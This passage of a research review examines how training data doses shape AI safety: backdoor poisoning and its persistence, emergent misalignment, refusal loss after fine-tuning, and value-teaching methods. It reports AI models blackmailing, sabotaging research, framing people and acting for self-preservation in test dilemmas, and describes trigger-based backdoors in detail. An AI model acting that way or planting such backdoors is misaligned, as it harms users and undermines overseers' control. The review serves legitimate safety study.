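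The safety conversations came from datasets of harmful requests and jailbreaks, so it is not surprising that they mainly taught the model to resist those. A developer therefore can't make up for missing coverage by adding more refusals. Increasing the safety share from 5% to 60% would use 165,000 more conversations and barely change the model's choices in moral dilemmas.

### Teaching reasons instead of actions

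*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a small amount of data can affect a model's behavior in situations very different from those in the data. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas where they acted as agents. In the three main tests, a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

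The researchers trained this model on several datasets. Some contained thousands of dilemmas much like the test, in which the AI system always behaved well. In another dataset, a user faced the dilemma and asked the assistant for advice. These conversations were quite different from the test because the model had no tools and its own future was not at stake.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
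|---|---|---|
| No extra data | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good actions alone had little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. A similar amount of data worked much better when the answers also explained the ethical reasons for acting well. The advice conversations matched the largest dataset's result using about 1/28 as many tokens.

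Training on the advice data worked as well on the three test dilemmas as training on similar dilemmas. On a broader automated audit of other kinds of behaviour, the model trained on the advice data did best overall, while training on dilemmas brought no comparable improvement.

Most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers. To produce the advice data, a Claude model wrote an answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A model trained on answers that had not been rewritten misbehaved in 19% of cases. Three million tokens could thus have almost no effect or nearly solve the problem, depending on how well the answers expressed the constitution's principles.

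The dose of 3 million tokens was about seven times the 420,000 tokens of poison that planted the gibberish backdoor. The 3 million figure understates the data needed for good conduct in general, because Claude Sonnet 4 had already gone through extensive safety training. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model misbehaved because nearly all of that training consisted of chats without tools, so it fell back on what it had learned about AI from fiction and other pretraining text. In support of this, the model behaved worse in a sabotage scenario when the AI system in it had a name other than Claude. The advice data probably extended an existing disposition to a context that safety training had neglected, rather than creating a new disposition.

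The team also trained a base model on documents before teaching it to chat. Training on about 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that followed the constitution significantly reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail or sabotage. In a larger experiment that used both stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories simply showed an AI system handling a difficult conversation calmly.

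These results look better than OpenAI's, even though the doses of stories were smaller than 340 million tokens. One reason may be that Anthropic's documents described the values and character of the assistant the model would later become. The later training also differed. Kutasov and colleagues used RL tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, and the benefit of the documents persisted, whereas OpenAI's RL rewarded only correct answers to technical problems.

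More varied RL tasks also helped. The researchers took existing chats about harmful requests and added longer instructions and descriptions of tools, without changing the requests. The tools were useless for these requests, but the model improved faster on the agentic dilemmas. Varying the setting can evidently provide some coverage without a new harmful request for every context.

#### Settling what an example means

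An example of good behaviour can be consistent with many principles. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on documents about valuing affordable things and another on documents about valuing American culture. Both copies then went through SFT on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example. The first became more likely to favour affordable art and transport, and the second to take pro-American positions in politics. The same examples generalized differently because the documents had given different reasons for them.

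In a more practical experiment, the team wrote documents explaining why an AI system should not do harm to preserve itself. They trained two models on 41 million tokens of this text, then applied SFT on ordinary conversations that showed the desired behaviour. They tested the models in the role of a company's email agent that learns it might be replaced. The training lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. SFT that included written reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%.

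They then varied the number of SFT examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a given result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer with plain answers and 10 times fewer with written reasoning. At the largest doses, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents if the SFT answers included reasoning. At those doses both versions had nearly stopped misbehaving, so the test was too easy to show whether one would generalize further.

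These experiments indicate that explanations can make each example more effective, at least in tests about self-preservation, but they do not show that the general problem is solved. In December 2026, seven months after Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of a team at the company, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalizes poorly. He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

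### Narrow data with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is the main evidence that broad conduct might need very little coverage. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators, recommended crimes and gave other harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it did so in 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to a wider set of 48. This would mean a large q in the coverage calculation, since training on one kind of situation affected the model's behavior in many others.

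Betley and colleagues also trained models on similar insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The implied intention therefore seemed to matter more than the code. In Nadaf's later experiments with a 14-billion-parameter model, however, the teaching version caused at least as much misalignment as the original, although the rates were at most 8%. Dubiński and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version misbehaved when a question included similar wording about education.

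#### Why a few thousand examples are enough

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on incorrect advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples per area. The misalignment also appeared in models without safety training, and after RL that rewarded incorrect answers. They looked for internal features that became more active after fine-tuning. The most influential one, which they call the toxic persona, was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

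Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining. Bad medical advice is more probable if the speaker is malicious or sarcastic, so fine-tuning on it makes the model more likely to respond as such a character in general. Pretraining has already linked the bad behaviours to each other, so the 6,000 examples do not have to teach each one separately. A small dose can therefore have a broad effect, as with the triggered jailbreak.

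The format of the examples also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as instructions and responses did. Training a model on text about a bad character apparently affects its behavior less than training it to answer as one. This may also help explain why OpenAI's documents about AI systems had so little effect on distant tests.

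#### How broad the effect is

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) question whether emergent misalignment is as general as it first appeared. They tested 822 real user prompts on models fine-tuned on insecure code or harmful advice. They used the original model's internal activity to measure each prompt's distance from the training data, then scored how malicious the fine-tuned model's answer was. Answers tended to be more malicious when the prompt was closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with close to zero before fine-tuning.

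The researchers grouped prompts before calculating the correlations and reported the layer of each model where the relationship was strongest, so individual answers would be harder to predict. Still, emergent misalignment fades with distance, like the effect of OpenAI's documents. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice roughly halved misaligned answers on average. Li, Dai and colleagues also dispute the persona explanation, because models instructed to act evil showed no similar relationship with distance. Their results count against a complete change of character in every context, but fine-tuning could still strengthen existing characters.

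The contrast with ordinary backdoors is clearer when the insecure code is tied to a trigger. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code when a request contained a particular trigger and secure code otherwise. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when the trigger was present. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also cites work by Chua and colleagues that did this in reasoning models.

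A backdoor can therefore switch on a broad disposition without training examples of every behaviour it includes. This weakens the argument that backdoors need little data only because their responses are narrow. But a disposition without a trigger would still have to outweigh the influence of ordinary training text.

#### Varying the share of bad data

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, always with 6,000 examples in total. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice (about 1,500 examples) was subtly incorrect. With code, it appeared once 75% of the examples (about 4,500) were insecure. Because adding incorrect examples always meant removing correct ones, the experiment can't show whether the number or the share of incorrect examples mattered.

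Both thresholds apply only to tests without special cues. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. When Dubiński and colleagues told models to answer in the form of code, misalignment appeared with as little as 5% insecure code in the training mix.

Variety also makes bad data more effective. Nadaf divided a fixed amount of bad advice among four subjects and found that this increased broad misalignment. The increase was larger than combining separately trained models or adding equally varied harmless data could explain. The result comes from one model, but it fits the idea that a model is more likely to learn something general when several subjects share a pattern.

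### Whether good conduct spreads as cheaply

Some evidence suggests that safety data generalizes across contexts. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that had been fine-tuned on insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and training it on a similar number of correct answers about health reduced the score to 0.5%. Health advice is unrelated to code, so the improvement had spread from one subject to others.

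These examples restored behaviour the model had shown before the bad fine-tuning, which is easier than teaching it for the first time. On a wider range of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels even after several times as much training, and the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, also report good results from short training. They had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and excessive agreement with users, one at a time. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and in larger models. However, generalizing from one deception test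 to another is narrower than generalizing from bad code to praise for dictators.

Evidence from training on text about AI systems is mixed. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, text showing good AI conduct had a much larger effect than text showing bad conduct and carried over better to held-out scenarios, so bad conduct does not always spread more easily. The large dose of good text changed how the models answered questions about AI dilemmas, but it did not protect them from emergent misalignment when the team later fine-tuned them on narrow bad data.

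Good and bad conduct are also held to different standards. Emergent misalignment is alarming when it appears in 20% of answers, but a model that is honest only 20% of the time is useless. Under the counting model, making a model reliably good would take much more data than making it sometimes bad, even if good and bad conduct generalized equally far.

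## What later training leaves of each

A model's training usually continues after it has learned a behaviour. A developer who adds text about well-behaved AI to pretraining still has to run SFT, preference training and RL, and customers may then fine-tune the finished model on their own data. This later training should affect backdoors and dispositions differently. Ordinary data almost never contains a backdoor's rare trigger, so training on it does not directly change the response to that trigger. A disposition such as honesty applies to nearly every conversation, so almost any later example could strengthen or weaken it.

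The measure K from Lu and colleagues, which describes how strongly training on one request affects the response to another, helps to make this more precise. Suppose that later training has M examples, that their average similarity to the contexts of the behaviour is K, and that each pushes against the behaviour with average strength g. Then, very roughly,

loss of the behaviour ≈ M × K × g.

This is only a sketch, because K changes during training and the effects of examples are not additive. For a rare trigger, K is close to zero, but M can be enormous. For a disposition, K is larger, and g can have either sign, because later data may support or undermine good conduct.

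### Clean training after poisoning

Souly and colleagues continued to train some of their poisoned Pythia models on clean text. In one run, they took a checkpoint from near the end of pretraining and trained it on five batches of poisoned samples, which taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. They then trained it on clean text for the remaining 995 batches of the original schedule, about 2 billion tokens. The attack success rate (ASR), here the share of triggered texts in which the model switches to German, fell roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of the clean training lowered it by about the same amount. The backdoor still partly worked at the end of the run.

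Training on clean text also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after a phrase that only resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped doing so.

Three other Pythia models were trained on at least 1,700 batches of clean text. All three started with an ASR of nearly 100%, but their poisoned samples had been arranged differently, and their backdoors faded at different speeds. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches. A high score straight after training therefore doesn't guarantee that a behaviour will last. Souly and colleagues don't conclude from these three runs which arrangement makes a backdoor last longest.

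Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 harmless examples after all the poisoned ones brought the attack success rate of the triggered jailbreak close to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples. The same number of harmless examples made little difference when the poisoned examples were spread among them, probably because later poisoned examples restored what the harmless ones had weakened. This would be a form of replay, the mixing of earlier training data into later training to preserve its effect. The constant-number finding therefore covers poison spread through a stage of training, but not the effect of a long clean stage afterwards.

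Examples aimed at the planted response weakened the backdoor much faster. The team fine-tuned two GPT-3.5-turbo models that switched to German after a trigger, using German questions with English answers. One model had been trained on 90 poisoned samples and the other on 180. The fine-tuning imitated safety training, with German standing in for harmful behaviour. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 brought the ASR below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first trained on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

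A developer could write such examples without knowing the trigger, because they train the model against the response itself. A rare trigger therefore protects a backdoor from ordinary data but not from these examples, although the developer would have to guess which response to target. Souly and colleagues add that the GPT-3.5 backdoor may have been unusually easy to remove, since OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of weights. They also cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into a Claude model and found that the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

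### A harmful command after SFT, DPO and RL

Hu and colleagues tested whether a pretraining backdoor survives a longer sequence of later training. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1%, or about 500,000 short documents, were poisoned. They then used clean SFT, DPO and RL to train each model as a command-line agent. They tested two triggers, a rare string and a common one that can appear in a user's request without the attacker's involvement. The table gives the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

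| Model size | Everyday trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

DPO and RL removed very little of the backdoor behavior. In the largest model, the rate for the everyday trigger was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. For the rare trigger it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The effect of SFT is harder to judge, because the base models had not yet learned the chat format and seldom issued the command.

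All three model sizes trained on the same amount of text and poison, so the larger models must have either learned the backdoor better or kept more of it. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models retain a rare association better through post-training. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for opinions about companies, where clean SFT left less of the effect in their largest model than in their smallest. Perhaps ordinary SFT data is more relevant to opinions than to an odd command, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

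Counting any success in 32 attempts is reasonable for an attack, because the attacker may need only one, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. A model with an 8% chance of issuing the command on each attempt would do so at least once in about 93% of sets of 32. For a disposition, a single lapse would count as a failure, and a model that is honest 99% of the time would avoid one across 32 independent attempts only 72% of the time. A backdoor can therefore lose most of its strength and still count as having survived, while a much smaller loss of honesty would be a problem.

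#### Why the everyday trigger lasted better

The rare trigger survived later training less well than the everyday one, which suggests that rarity isn't all that protects a backdoor. But an everyday trigger can still be rare in post-training data. The strings in this experiment would be common on a particular company's computers but probably almost absent from the SFT examples, so later training had little chance to correct the response to them.

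The everyday trigger was also a family of related strings. The agent responded to members of the family that were not in the poison about as often as to those that were, so it had learned a category. A meaningful category may be easier to learn or retain than a meaningless string. If so, dispositions may have the same advantage, since their contexts are meaningful too. However, nothing in the post-training data opposed this command, whereas much of it may affect how honest or careful a model is.

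#### The same number of tokens, a different result

After later training, the model poisoned with 2,500 short documents and the rare trigger still produced the harmful command on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents totalled only about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that were enough for gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor still clearly worked after SFT and DPO at a dose of 1 million tokens, also in a corpus of 100 billion. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, ten times that dose left the model producing the harmful command on less than 1% of prompts. Even among backdoors, then, the dose needed depends on the behaviour and on the training it has to survive.

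The low-dose figures come from single runs and are imprecise. At the 0.1% dose, the three runs with the rare trigger averaged 10.5%, but one ended at 20.0%, so the other two must have averaged about 6%.

#### Descriptions and demonstrations

The kind of document mattered more than any other factor in the study. Documents that described the behaviour had a far more lasting effect than those that demonstrated it. In the largest model, descriptions gave the 92.7% and 10.5% in the table, while demonstrations gave 3.2% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the model a pattern of response, which training on clean chats then overwrites, while descriptions teach it something more like a belief. Clean training can teach a model how to use its tools without contradicting that belief.

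This fits the safety experiments in which documents about an assistant's values made later examples more effective. It also gives some reason to expect that the effects of text explaining good conduct will last longer through later training than those of an equal amount of sample dialogue, although the planted behaviour here was only a fixed string.

### Refusals and values after chemistry lessons

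Minder and colleagues ran a similar test on safety behaviour. Their 3-billion-parameter models had all gone through SFT with about 30,000 safety conversations, and some had also trained on short comments expressing an assistant's values. The researchers then trained the models on 60,000 examples of educational chemistry. The ASR, here the share of plain harmful requests that a model answers, rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model.

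Training a model to answer every request it sees can weaken its refusals, even if none of those requests is harmful. Chemistry lessons, for example, contain no argument for answering harmful requests, but they consist of requests followed by helpful answers, so K between a chemistry question and a harmful request is probably well above zero. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a new subject would therefore see no obvious warning in the data that the model will become less safe.

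Values held up somewhat better. After the chemistry training, all the models did worse on questions about the constitution and on moral dilemmas, but those trained on the value comments from the start of pretraining still scored higher than the others. That early training did not clearly protect against the loss of refusals. The researchers had to change the scoring for this comparison because the models could no longer reliably answer with a single letter.

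The team mixed 3,000 of the original safety conversations into the chemistry data, where they made up about 5% of the total. This replay brought the attack success rate back to roughly 2% in every model, and the scores for values largely recovered. SFT had used ten times as many safety conversations, so keeping the behaviour took less data than teaching it.

It is unclear whether 3,000 conversations would also be enough for much longer chemistry training. A fixed number might be enough if replay works like poison spread through a training run, but if the chemistry examples act as contrary text, the number of conversations needed should grow with the number of those examples. Minder and colleagues tried only one amount of replay and one amount of chemistry, so their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

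#### Disturbing a model without training it

In separate tests, the team also removed the direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with refusal and changed the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Both changes broke refusals in all the models, most of all in those trained on value comments. Choices in moral dilemmas hardly changed with the new marker, and the models with early comments stayed ahead even after the team removed the refusal direction.

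Minder and colleagues conclude that values are more deeply ingrained than refusals. Their evidence suggests this, but the two tests measure different things. For refusals, the models wrote free answers, and one harmful answer in five counted as a failure. For values, the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to two written options. A disturbance can change what a model writes without changing which of the two options it assigns the higher probability.

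#### Benign training on a larger scale

Tice and colleagues found hardly any loss after a much larger amount of harmless training. They fine-tuned their finished models on 1.86 million conversations about Python code and multiple-choice questions, which came to 728 million tokens, nearly a fifth as many as in the original SFT. Throughout this training, each model picked the bad action about as often as it had at the end of post-training. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI kept its advantage, and the ordinary model did not drift back towards its higher rate from before post-training.

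This looks better than the chemistry result, but refusing harmful requests and making choices in AI dilemmas are different behaviours. Minder and colleagues also found that choices in dilemmas held up better than refusals. The later data was a mixture of midtraining and SFT material, so the models had already been trained on it or on very similar data. Training on an unfamiliar subject would probably have changed them more.

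By contrast, fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad advice about health or finance, made all of the models broadly misaligned, whatever text they had been pretrained on. In terms of the sketch above, 728 million tokens with g near zero did less damage than narrow datasets that trained directly against good conduct. A persistence test on harmless data therefore gives little idea of how harmful data would affect a model.

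### SFT and RL without safety data

Zhao and colleagues, whose midtraining corpus combined harmful and ordinary requests with written reasoning, tested how well refusals last after further training without safety data. They fine-tuned models on about 10,000 general examples and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on plain and disguised harmful requests.

| Safety data before SFT | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
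|---|---|---|---|
| None, SFT answers by the model itself | 26.3% | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| None, SFT answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.3% | 29.1% | 20.4% |
| Safety Pretraining, 2.7 billion tokens | 37.1% | 17.3% | 15.9% |
| Tice and colleagues, 1.3 billion tokens | 28.0% | 14.5% | 18.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 0.2 billion tokens | 11.2% | 7.6% | 5.1% |

For the models midtrained on the smallest corpus, training on 10,000 examples without safety content raised the ASR by only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Without safety examples in SFT, the two larger corpora gave no advantage over a base model that wrote its own SFT answers, although models trained on these corpora had done better than that base model at every size when SFT included such examples. What the models learned from the larger corpora seems to have affected their refusals only when SFT also taught safety.

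The first two rows are a reason for caution, because they differ only in which model wrote the SFT answers. Both start from the same base models and contain no safety data at any stage, yet at 4 billion parameters the ASR is 13.6% in one and 29.1% in the other. The models trained on the two larger corpora did not write their own SFT answers either, which may account for some of their poor results. However, the team repeated the comparison with answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both the plain and the midtrained model. Averaged over three SFT mixes, the ASR at 4 billion parameters was 26.2% without midtraining and 9.4% with it, so who wrote the answers does not fully explain the advantage of midtraining.

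The SFT examples were also unusually likely to preserve what the models had learned before. They followed the same pattern of reasoning as the midtraining data, working through the goal of a request and its consequences, which a customer's fine-tuning data would seldom do. The plain 4-billion-parameter model's ASR even fell from 34.1% to 13.6% during this SFT, although none of the examples were about safety.

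#### Reinforcement learning

The team then ran two versions of RL on 5,000 prompts. One mixed safety prompts with general ones and rewarded safe answers, and the other used only general prompts. Leaving out safety lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points for the plain 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 points for the midtrained model. These figures compare the two runs, so they do not show how much safety either model lost from start to finish.

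The midtrained model finished 5.9 points ahead when RL included safety prompts. Without those prompts, its lead must have been about 17.7 points, roughly three times as large. A developer who tests only models that have gone through well-designed safety RL could easily underestimate how much the earlier safety data contributes.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose elasticity as a general reason why safety training is fragile. Elasticity is the tendency of an aligned model to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. One part of it, resistance, is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. The other part, rebound, means that the more thoroughly developers have aligned a model, the faster it reverts when further fine-tuning pushes the other way.

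The theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it briefly. Suppose that a model has learned from a large pretraining set of size D₁ and a small alignment set of size D₂, and that a developer then adds a little unrelated data. The fit to both older sets gets worse, but the fit to the alignment set gets worse faster, by a factor of about D₁/D₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the distance between the model's output and each dataset, then

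D₁ × Δ₁ ≈ D₂ × Δ₂.

The same rule applies to two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches both but stretches the weaker one further. Dataset size corresponds to the spring's stiffness. Tice and colleagues used 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in SFT, so on this theory a small disturbance should shift what SFT taught almost 140 times as far as what pretraining taught.

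In experiments by Ji and colleagues, the performance of aligned models fell quickly under further fine-tuning, then much more slowly as they neared their pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. This counts against the idea that a fixed number of safety examples is enough for models of any scale. If the pretraining corpus grows tenfold while the alignment set stays the same, the alignment should become easier to undo.

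Other results fit the theory less well. Tice and colleagues looked for elasticity in their benign fine-tuning and saw none. Their 728 million tokens were a large fraction of the SFT data, so the disturbance should have been large enough to notice. Under the spring rule, a larger safety corpus should also hold up better, but the smallest of three corpora did best in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

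The formula may go wrong because it uses only the sizes of the datasets and assumes that their contents are unrelated. It does not include K. Real fine-tuning data can resemble the alignment data closely or hardly at all, and a few thousand replayed conversations can reverse the effect of 60,000 others.

Later training should easily undo five poisoned batches among 143,000, yet the German backdoor took a long time to fade. This suggests that a small dataset can have a lasting effect if later data rarely includes the same context. It doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem covers only disturbances much smaller than the alignment set, and the clean text that followed the poison was about 200 times larger than the poison.

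### Putting fine-tuning data into pretraining

If later training tends to damage earlier learning, one remedy is to leave less for later training to teach. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) tested this for specialist knowledge. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, mixing in a dataset of about 300 million tokens on music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. The specialist share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and 5% amounted to about 33 passes through the dataset. They then fine-tuned each model on the same dataset, as a company normally would, and compared it with a model trained on that data only during fine-tuning.

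Including a field's data in pretraining reduced the final error on unseen text from that field by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for proofs and 2.0% for music. These reductions are small, but without the early data, a model needed 1.75 times as much pretraining to reach the same result on music. On proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model that had seen the data in pretraining did better than a 3-billion-parameter model that had not.

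The models with early exposure also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning. They had already learned much of the material, so they needed less adjustment. When the team replayed general text during fine-tuning, early exposure still helped at every level of replay they tried.

Repetition did less harm in pretraining than in fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned only on specialist text began to overfit after about five passes, getting better at the training examples and worse at new ones. When the same text made up 5% of pretraining, 33 passes caused less overfitting. The surrounding general text seems to keep a model from simply memorizing the examples. Smaller shares of specialist text worked better in longer training runs. Very small datasets worked better when added later in pretraining than when included from the start.

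Baek and colleagues measured knowledge, so applying their percentages to safety would be a guess. The mechanism might carry over in two ways. If pretraining includes safety conversations, the model has less new behaviour to learn during SFT and may retain it longer. And if pretraining includes a company's chemistry data, later fine-tuning on chemistry can be shorter, which should leave refusals more intact. Replay would still be necessary in both cases, because Minder and colleagues' models were trained on the value comments from the first token and their refusals still collapsed after the chemistry training.

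### How much pretraining text matters

Some researchers think post-training matters so much more than pretraining that all of this is a secondary concern. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, argued this in 2025 in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, a reply to people who feared that stories about dangerous AI would make AI dangerous. It calls pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment.

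The essay's main evidence is the behaviour of existing assistants. Claude mostly acts like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and very little like a fictional robot. It also appears to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which is uncommon in internet text. When it misbehaves, for instance by flattering users, the cause is more often something post-training rewarded than something in the text it was trained on. According to the essay, RL on hard problems will probably become even more important and will teach models to pursue success at the expense of other instructions.

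The paper also discusses an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude on invented documents, some of which described it as a model that constantly cheats on its tasks. Training on these made Claude cheat more. Every kind of post-training that dealt with the model's behaviour then reduced the cheating sharply, though a slight increase remained in one condition. The paper concludes that such effects are real but occur only when the text is very prominent and little later training corrects them.

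Several experiments support this view. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that RL on technical problems changed their models' behaviour in chats more than the documents about AI did. Tice and colleagues found that the base model trained on text about badly behaved AI was worse than the ordinary one before post-training but better after it. They suggest that a model with a clearer idea of bad conduct may be easier to train out of it. However, in some runs that added the bad text in other ways, the harm lasted through post-training.

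The evidence against the essay comes from behaviour that post-training did not target. Tice and colleagues found that text about well-behaved AI still improved choices in AI dilemmas after post-training aimed mainly at misuse. In Minder and colleagues' study, early comments changed choices in moral dilemmas, but extra safety conversations in SFT did not. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of Claude's misconduct in agentic dilemmas, which its safety training had hardly covered, also counts against the essay. A reader similarly objected in a comment on the essay that a model falls back on characters from pretraining in situations unlike anything in post-training.

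Both positions can be right about different situations. Post-training largely determines how a model behaves in the contexts it covers, and pretraining has more influence in contexts that post-training misses. So pretraining data helps with refusing straightforward harmful requests mostly as a safeguard against post-training that neglects safety. It matters more for a broad disposition, because no set of post-training examples covers every context in which the disposition should appear.

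The essay also argues that one more story about AI is "a drop in the ocean" of training text. This is plausible for stories about AI in general, because there is plenty of competing text, but less convincing for a story about one particular model. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project mentions an expert who worries more about documents that name a specific system, because a later model might identify with it. A model's name appears fairly rarely in training text, so it could work a little like a trigger, and a small number of documents might be enough to have an effect.

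The balance may also shift as post-training grows. The essay predicted that reasoning-focused training would rise from 1–10% of all computation to about half by 2026, though it noted that a share of computation need not equal a share of influence. Minder and colleagues say that some developers already use about as much computation for RL as for pretraining, but they have not tested whether their own models' values survive any RL. The runs in which safety outlasted general-purpose RL used only 5,000 prompts.

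## Choosing how much safety data to mix in

Developers deciding how much safety data to mix in have few measured thresholds to guide them. Most studies of broad conduct tested only one amount. The main exceptions are *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, which each tested a range of amounts. The table lists the doses in these and other studies, with the gibberish backdoor in the first row for comparison.

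| Study | Tokens | Share of the stage's data | Stage | Behaviour tested | Search for a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 420,000 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | Pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | Partial: 100 documents failed, 250 worked |
| Kutasov and colleagues | 3 million | – | Extra training of a finished assistant | Harmful acts in agentic dilemmas | No |
| Li, Wichers and colleagues | 41 million | – | Midtraining | Harmful acts by an email agent | Only for the SFT that followed |
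| Zhao and colleagues | 200 million | All | Midtraining | Refusal of harmful requests | No |
| OpenAI | 340 million | All | Midtraining | AI dilemmas, chats, agentic tasks | No |
| Minder and colleagues | 2.7 billion | 0.55% | Pretraining | Values, moral dilemmas, jailbreaks | Only for safety data in SFT |
| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion, or 500 million late | About 1%, or half of a final stage | Pretraining and midtraining | AI dilemmas | No |
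| O'Brien and colleagues | 10 million to 1.8 billion | Half in the main run | Midtraining | Keeping misconduct inside a marked context | Yes, nine doses |
| *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* | 1 million to 1 billion | Half | Midtraining | Following a charter instead of seeking profit | Yes, several doses |

Teams that tried a single amount of data for broad conduct used between 3 million and 5.5 billion tokens, a more than 1,800-fold range. Much of this spread is probably due to their different starting points. For example, Kutasov and colleagues worked on an assistant that already had safety training, whereas Tice and colleagues trained from scratch. A developer will learn more from the row closest to their own situation than from an average.

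### What happened when researchers varied the dose

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model to learn the useful part of a fine-tuning dataset without generalizing the harmful part. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model, then midtrained the model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, marked by the token. They then fine-tuned the model to give risky advice in that mode and tested it without the token. A comparison model that had the same fine-tuning but was not trained on the documents gave risky advice on 49% of new questions and misbehaved in 41% of cases on six broader tests.

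The effect was small with 10 million tokens of documents. The rates were lowest with 300 million tokens, at 26% and 19%, and rose to 38% and 26% with 1.8 billion. Each dose had only one midtraining run, so part of the rise could be chance. The team's main model, midtrained on a different sample of 300 million tokens, scored 21% and 17%. On risky advice, the two runs at 300 million tokens differed by 5 points, compared with the 12-point rise from 300 million to 1.8 billion.

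O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents themselves caused the rise. Each one describes bad behaviour and restricts it to the marked mode, and a model may learn the description more readily than the restriction. Documents that show only good conduct might not have this problem, but more safety text may not always be better.

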